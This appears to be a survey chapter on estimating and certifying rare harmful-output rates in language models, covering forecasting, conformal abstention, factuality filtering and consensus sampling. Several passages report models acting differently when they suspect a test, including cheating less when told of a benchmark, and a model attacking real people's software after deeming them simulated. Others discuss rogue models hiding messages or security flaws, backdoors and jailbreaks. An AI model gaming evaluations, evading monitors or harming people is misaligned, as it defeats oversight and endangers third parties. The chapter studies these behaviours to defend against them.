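Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often random prompts make a model output a particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. To check the estimates, they ran each of their three small models (one to four layers) about 4.3 billion times on each kind of prompt.

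One method can estimate the probability of a rare output without sampling it. It splits the model's final activations into two parts, assumes that the parts vary independently, and combines each first part with every second part, so the 65,536 runs provide 4.3 billion artificial samples. If the parts are not independent, the estimate can be far too low. For example, suppose the output occurs exactly when both parts take unusual values, and each part does so for one prompt in 1,000. The method would estimate that the output occurs for one prompt in a million. But if the same prompts make both parts unusual, the true rate is one in 1,000.

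The method chooses the parts to be uncorrelated, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, which can bias the estimate. In Wu and Hilton's tests, this kind of method did better than ordinary sampling but generally worse than importance sampling. They are still interested in it because importance sampling requires finding prompts that cause the rare output, which may be too difficult.

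Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each prompt and look at how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-b},$$

and estimate $b$ and $c$ from the ten riskiest prompts. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with every tenfold increase in $n$, so one prompt in 10,000 should exceed $10^{-2}$ and one in 100,000 should exceed $10^{-1}$.

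Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. Across all test sizes, 34% of such forecasts were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful response.

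The forecast fails if the worst prompts are unlike the rest. Suppose a model gives harmful instructions whenever a prompt contains a secret code word, and one prompt in ten million contains it. The riskiest of 900 ordinary prompts give no evidence of this behavior.

A proof that errors can occur only in a share $w$ of uses also reduces the number of samples needed. We can then sample only from those uses and certify an error rate of $\varepsilon/w$ there, which takes about $3w/\varepsilon$ samples. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this idea for ordinary software. It could work for a chatbot if 99% of questions either receive fixed answers that people have already checked or go through an exact filter that enforces the rule. Certifying an error rate of one in a million would then take 30,000 samples instead of 3 million.

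### Prompts in use differ from test prompts

A certificate covers the distribution of prompts in the test. If no prompt is more than $r$ times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most $r$ times the rate in the test. Without such a limit, a test that finds no errors doesn't bound the error rate in use, because the model's errors may all occur on prompts that are rare in the test and common in use.

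Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. A test that includes only the original wording would almost certainly miss this risk.

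Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was about 0.18 among test prompts, but less than 0.06 between test prompts and real ones. This is expected, since most users do not ask for harmful content, but it means that the error rate on such a test cannot be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use. The comparison also does not show whether the test prompts resemble those of real attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

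### Users who look for failures

A low average error rate does not protect against attackers, who choose their prompts and can repeat them. Angell and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests with no tricks in the wording. The model's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one response was harmful for 74% of the requests.

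Developers can instead measure how much effort an attack takes. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), AISI's testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time to find a general method rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

When skilled testers fail to break a model, the strength of this evidence for its safety depends on how often they would succeed against other models. In an example from Kaur, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, which raises a 50% probability to 90%. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. To estimate these rates, a developer has to try the same attack on models already known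 to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur notes that laboratories often build unsafe reference models but almost never publish how often the attack succeeds against them.

### Models that suspect a test

Even identical prompts may not be enough if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model errs only when it does not suspect a test, and it suspects a test in 90% of test cases, whatever the prompt. Then only 300,000 of 3 million clean samples show how it behaves without suspicion. They certify a rate of 10 in a million instead of one in a million, or 12,000 undesired outputs a week among 1.2 billion users. If the model suspects a test in every test case, the samples certify nothing about its behaviour in use.

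This is a worst case, because a model may think it is being tested and behave no differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal activations linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice. But cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

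A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the result tentative.

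Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that harms people only when it believes they are simulated may behave worse in a test than in use, so a developer cannot assume that test results always err in the same direction.

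Sampling the outputs that real users receive avoids the problem, because the measured rate then includes any change in the model's behavior on prompts that look like tests. Three million random outputs from one week, all correctly judged acceptable, would certify a rate of at most one in a million for that week. That rate may not hold the next week, when the prompts may be different, and users may have received 1,200 undesired outputs by the time the results are in.

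## Lowering the error rate by declining to answer

Most of the lower bounds on errors weaken or disappear if the model may abstain, because a refusal doesn't count as an error. But the model then gives fewer correct answers.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions. It answers 600 of them correctly with probability 0.99 each, and 200 with probability 0.7. The other 200 ask for strangers' birthdays, and a guess is right one time in 365. If we know these probabilities, we can let the model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold:

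| Threshold | Refusals | Errors | Correct answers lost | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 265 | 0 | 26.5% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 66 | fewer than 1 | 8.3% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 6 | 141 | 1.0% |

Refusing the birthdays removes 199 errors and loses almost no correct answers. Refusing the middle group as well removes 60 more errors but loses 140 correct answers, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The first policy would score highest on a test that gives no credit for abstaining.

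Some refusals are unavoidable. If a model that always answers has error rate $\mu$, and at most a share $\alpha$ of the answers it gives may be wrong, it must refuse at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of all questions, a bound that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits to Kotte. For $\alpha = 5\%$, this is 227 of the 1,000 questions. Only a selector that refuses nothing but wrong answers could achieve it. A selector that knows just the probabilities can't tell which answers in the middle group are wrong, and it has to refuse 304.

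### Choosing the threshold from labelled questions

In practice, nobody knows the probability that an answer is right. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that can turn even a poor confidence score into a guarantee, using a set of labelled examples. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply it to refusals as follows:

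1. Collect $n$ questions with known answers, called the calibration set.
2. For each question, generate the model's default answer and ten random alternatives. Ask the model how many of the ten agree with the default answer, and use that number as the score.
3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong default answers that score at least that high. Call this number $k$.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which $(k+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$.
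5. In use, give the default answer if its score reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstain.

With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers.

The procedure guarantees that the model answers the next question wrongly with probability at most $\alpha$, provided that the $n$ calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable. This means that every order of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one source. The lowest threshold that lets through at most $\alpha(n+1)$ errors on all $n+1$ questions would meet this bound, because each question is equally likely to be the new one. In practice we don't know whether the new answer is wrong, so the procedure adds 1 to the count of calibration errors as if it were. Its threshold is therefore at least as high, and raising the threshold never lets through more errors.

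The added 1 matters most when the calibration set is small. With 20 calibration questions from TriviaQA and a limit of 10%, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measured an average error rate of 12.5% without the added 1 and 6.4% with it. It can also make a calibration set too small to use. With 15 questions and a limit of 5%, even $k = 0$ gives 1/16, or 6.3%, so the model refuses every question. A limit of one in a million needs at least 999,999 calibration questions, which is on the same order as the number of samples needed to certify that rate by testing.

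### What the average hides

This guarantee limits the error probability averaged over both calibration sets and new questions, so the error rate with a particular calibration set may exceed the limit. With 1,000 independent calibration questions and a 5% limit, a bound from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues shows only that the error rate is at most 8.8% for 95% of calibration sets.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over subjects. In the example with 1,000 questions, a limit of 8% allows the model to answer everything except the birthdays, which gives an overall error rate of 6.6%. The guarantee holds even though someone who asks only questions from the middle group gets a wrong answer 30% of the time. Because it is an average, it can fail if the mix of questions changes.

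The limit applies to errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. The next table shows results for Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, with the largest calibration sets. Temporal Sequences contains puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. "Agreement" is a refined version of the score described above, and "probability" is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

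| Questions | Limit | Score | Refused | Wrong share of all questions | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | Agreement | 12% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Agreement | 33% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Probability | 61% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | Agreement | 12% | 14.2% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | Agreement | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |
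| TriviaQA | 10% | Probability | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |

The error rate stayed below the limit in every row, but on TriviaQA, halving the limit made the answers the model gave less reliable. Among the highest scores, agreement no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, so the model met the stricter limit mainly by answering fewer questions. With a simpler version of the score that counts only whole matches, the model declined every TriviaQA question at the 10% limit once the calibration set had 300 questions, because the wrong answers with which all ten alternatives agreed were enough to exceed the limit. Any score based on agreement will rate a wrong answer highly if the model repeats it every time.

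Users may care more about what share of the answers they receive are wrong. This share can rise as the threshold rises, as it did on TriviaQA, so the proof above doesn't apply to it. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), a method called COIN controls this share with high probability by using upper confidence bounds instead of the simple correction.

Mistakes in grading weaken the guarantee too. For Temporal Sequences, a language model graded the answers. After checking 100 of its decisions by hand, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues could guarantee only that the expected true error rate was at most 5 percentage points above the measured one. A 5% limit on the measured rate may therefore allow a true rate of 10%.

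### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer may contain one false claim among ten true ones, and refusing the whole answer would waste the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove individual claims instead:

1. Have the model answer each calibration prompt and split every answer into separate claims.
2. Generate five more answers to the prompt, and score each claim by how many of them contain it.
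3. Have people label each claim as true or false.
4. For each calibration prompt, find the lowest safe cutoff, above which every remaining claim is true.
5. Sort these cutoffs and choose the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
6. In use, delete every claim that scores below the chosen cutoff and merge the others into a new answer.

Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and only the third is false. The safe cutoff is just above 3, so the fourth claim is also removed, even though it is true.

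With 49 calibration prompts and $\alpha = 20\%$, the method uses the 40th lowest cutoff. If the prompts are exchangeable, the new prompt's own safe cutoff is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 50th among all 50 cutoffs. With probability 40/50, it is therefore no higher than the chosen cutoff, and every remaining claim is true. The method guarantees that the whole shortened answer is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$, averaged over calibration sets and prompts. An answer with no claims left counts as correct.

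Mohri and Hashimoto tested this method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For short biographies, it raised the share of entirely correct answers from about 25–30% to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, removing a tenth raised it by about as much. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed his date of birth and three supposed award nominations but kept his employer and profession.

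When the researchers repeatedly split each dataset into 25 prompts for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. Much of this variation may come from the small test sets, but a developer with only 25 labelled prompts cannot know how good a particular cutoff is.

The labels recorded only whether claims were true, so the guarantee does not cover misleading omissions. In a mathematical argument, deleting one step can also leave a later step without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning.

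### Combining several models

Both conformal methods need someone who can recognise an error. That may be impossible if a model hides a secret message in an ordinary-looking image or plants a subtle security flaw in a long program. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that needs no labels and no definition of harm. It combines $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are safe, although nobody has to know which ones. For a given prompt, the algorithm

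1. picks one of the $k$ models at random and generates a response $y$,
2. calculates the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$,
3. returns $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}},$$

4. otherwise starts again, and abstains after $R$ failed rounds.

Suppose $k=3$ and $s=2$. If all three models assign the same probability to a response, the algorithm accepts it. If a rogue model assigns it 50% and the other two assign it one in a billion, the algorithm accepts it with a probability of about six in a billion.

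The proof of the risk bound is short. The chance of generating $y$ in a given round is the average of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying it by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the $s$ smallest, which is no larger than the average over any $s$ models, including the safe ones. Adding this up over all harmful responses and over at most $R$ rounds gives

$$\text{risk} \le R \times \text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}.$$

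If two models each insert a security flaw once in a billion responses and the third always does, the risk with ten rounds is at most one in 100 million. The bound holds for every prompt and every set of harmful responses, but it weakens as the safe models' error rates rise. If each of them errs on 20% of responses to a prompt, the bound for ten rounds is 200%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

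The method also does little to prevent hallucinations that the models share. If three models have no information about a person's birthday and each gives every date a probability of 1/365, their distributions are identical, so the algorithm returns a random date in the first round.

### When the models disagree

The algorithm abstains if the safe models rarely give similar probabilities to the same responses. The overlap of a group of models is $\Delta = \sum_y \min_i p_i(y)$, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no response in common. If more than half of the models are safe, then

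$$\Pr[\text{abstain}] \le \left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{s}\right)^R,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest overlap of any $k-s+1$ of the safe models. For three models, of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2, this is $0.9^R$. Ten rounds allow the algorithm to abstain up to 35% of the time. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the risk bound from 10 to 44 times the risk of the safe models.

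A useful bound on abstention requires a safe majority, but the risk bound does not. With $s = 1$, one unsafe model can force the algorithm to abstain by assigning zero probability to everything the others produce.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir tested consensus sampling on images from the open model Janus-Pro-7B. Two sources generated ordinary images, and a third hid a 20-digit number in each image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such images in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four. However, the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%.

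Independently trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, because small differences in style accumulate. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir call this a crucial limitation and point to earlier experiments by Vyas and colleagues, which found little overlap even between models trained the same way. Short or tightly specified answers overlap more. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir also suggest having large models write brief hints for a small, more trustworthy model, which then writes the response.

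A rogue model can still affect the output slightly. It can only choose one of $R$ responses from the safe models or make the algorithm abstain, so it can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per response. With $R=15$ rounds, this is 4 bits, so leaking the 67-bit hidden number would take at least 17 responses. Backdoors, which make a model misbehave on a secret trigger, are hard to use against the method because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than $k-s$ models. But jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, often work on many models at once.

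*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less. If every round fails, it returns one of the rejected responses with probability 1/2. But Kalai, Kalai and Zamir prove that any method that abstains less than theirs on the same models must have a higher worst-case ratio of its risk to that of the $s$ safest models.

### Asking whether an output is valid

A learner may need fewer refusals if it can find out which outputs are valid. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced this idea into the theory of generative models. The learner in that paper receives random valid examples and can check whether any string is invalid. Given a family of candidate models, it aims for an error rate of at most $\varepsilon_2$ and a loss at most $\varepsilon_1$ higher than that of the best candidate that never produces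 an invalid string. The loss measures how poorly a model covers the source.

A learner that must choose a model from the family may need a very large number of queries. Suppose every training example is the number 0. Model $i$ outputs 0 half the time and $i$ otherwise, and only one of a million possible values of $i$ is valid. The learner would have to find that value by trial and error. If it is allowed to build a model outside the family, it can output 0 every time.

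The general algorithm also builds its own model:

1. Find the model in the family that fits the examples best among those that cannot produce any known invalid string.
2. Generate outputs from it and ask about each one. If all are valid, return this model.
3. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list of known errors and repeat.
4. If no model has passed after a fixed number of rounds, pick one of the earlier models at random. Keep an output only if some later model could also produce it, and otherwise output a fixed valid string.

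The last step works because later models avoid the errors already found, so the strings they share with an earlier model are rarely invalid. The fixed string could be "I don't know", if that counts as valid.

For a family of $|Q|$ models and a loss between 0 and 1, the number of queries is roughly $\ln|Q|/(\varepsilon_1^2\varepsilon_2)$, ignoring a constant factor. With a million models, $\varepsilon_1 = 10\%$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 1\%$, this is about 140,000. The computation may be much harder. Hanneke and colleagues assume a subroutine that solves the first step exactly, and with these numbers their proof allows 320 rounds. For a large neural network, each round could require a new training run, with no guarantee of finding the best model. They also consider matching the best model whose error rate is at most a given limit. The number of queries is still manageable, but they leave open whether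 a fast algorithm exists, even with such a subroutine.

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, identified two easier cases. If the family contains the true source, ordinary training with the usual logarithmic loss needs no queries, and $\ln|Q|/\min(\varepsilon_1^2, \varepsilon_2)$ examples are enough, again up to a constant factor. This doesn't contradict the bound on birthdays, because a family that allows every possible assignment of birthdays has an $\ln|Q|$ of about 5.9 per person, so an error rate of 1% takes hundreds of examples per person.

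In the second case, the set of valid strings has a limited VC dimension $D$. The learner trains a model, uses queries to estimate which strings are valid, and restricts the model to those. Rittler and Chaudhuri show that about $D/\varepsilon_2$ queries are often enough, up to logarithmic factors. For birthdays, an error rate of 1% requires on the order of 100 queries per person. Finding a single birthday by trying dates one by one would take about 180 queries on average, so a developer may prefer to let the model abstain.
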